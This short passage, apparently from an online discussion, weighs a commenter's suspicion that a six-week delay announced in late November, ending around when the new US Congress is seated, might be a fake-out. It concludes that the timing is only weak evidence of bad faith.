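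In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the November delay, Heather A. Cam pointed out that the six weeks would end at about when the new US Congress was seated, and was "slightly more scared that this is a fake out". A sincere six-week delay announced at the end of November would end on the same date, so the timing is very weak evidence of bad faith, and a slight increase in suspicion is about right.
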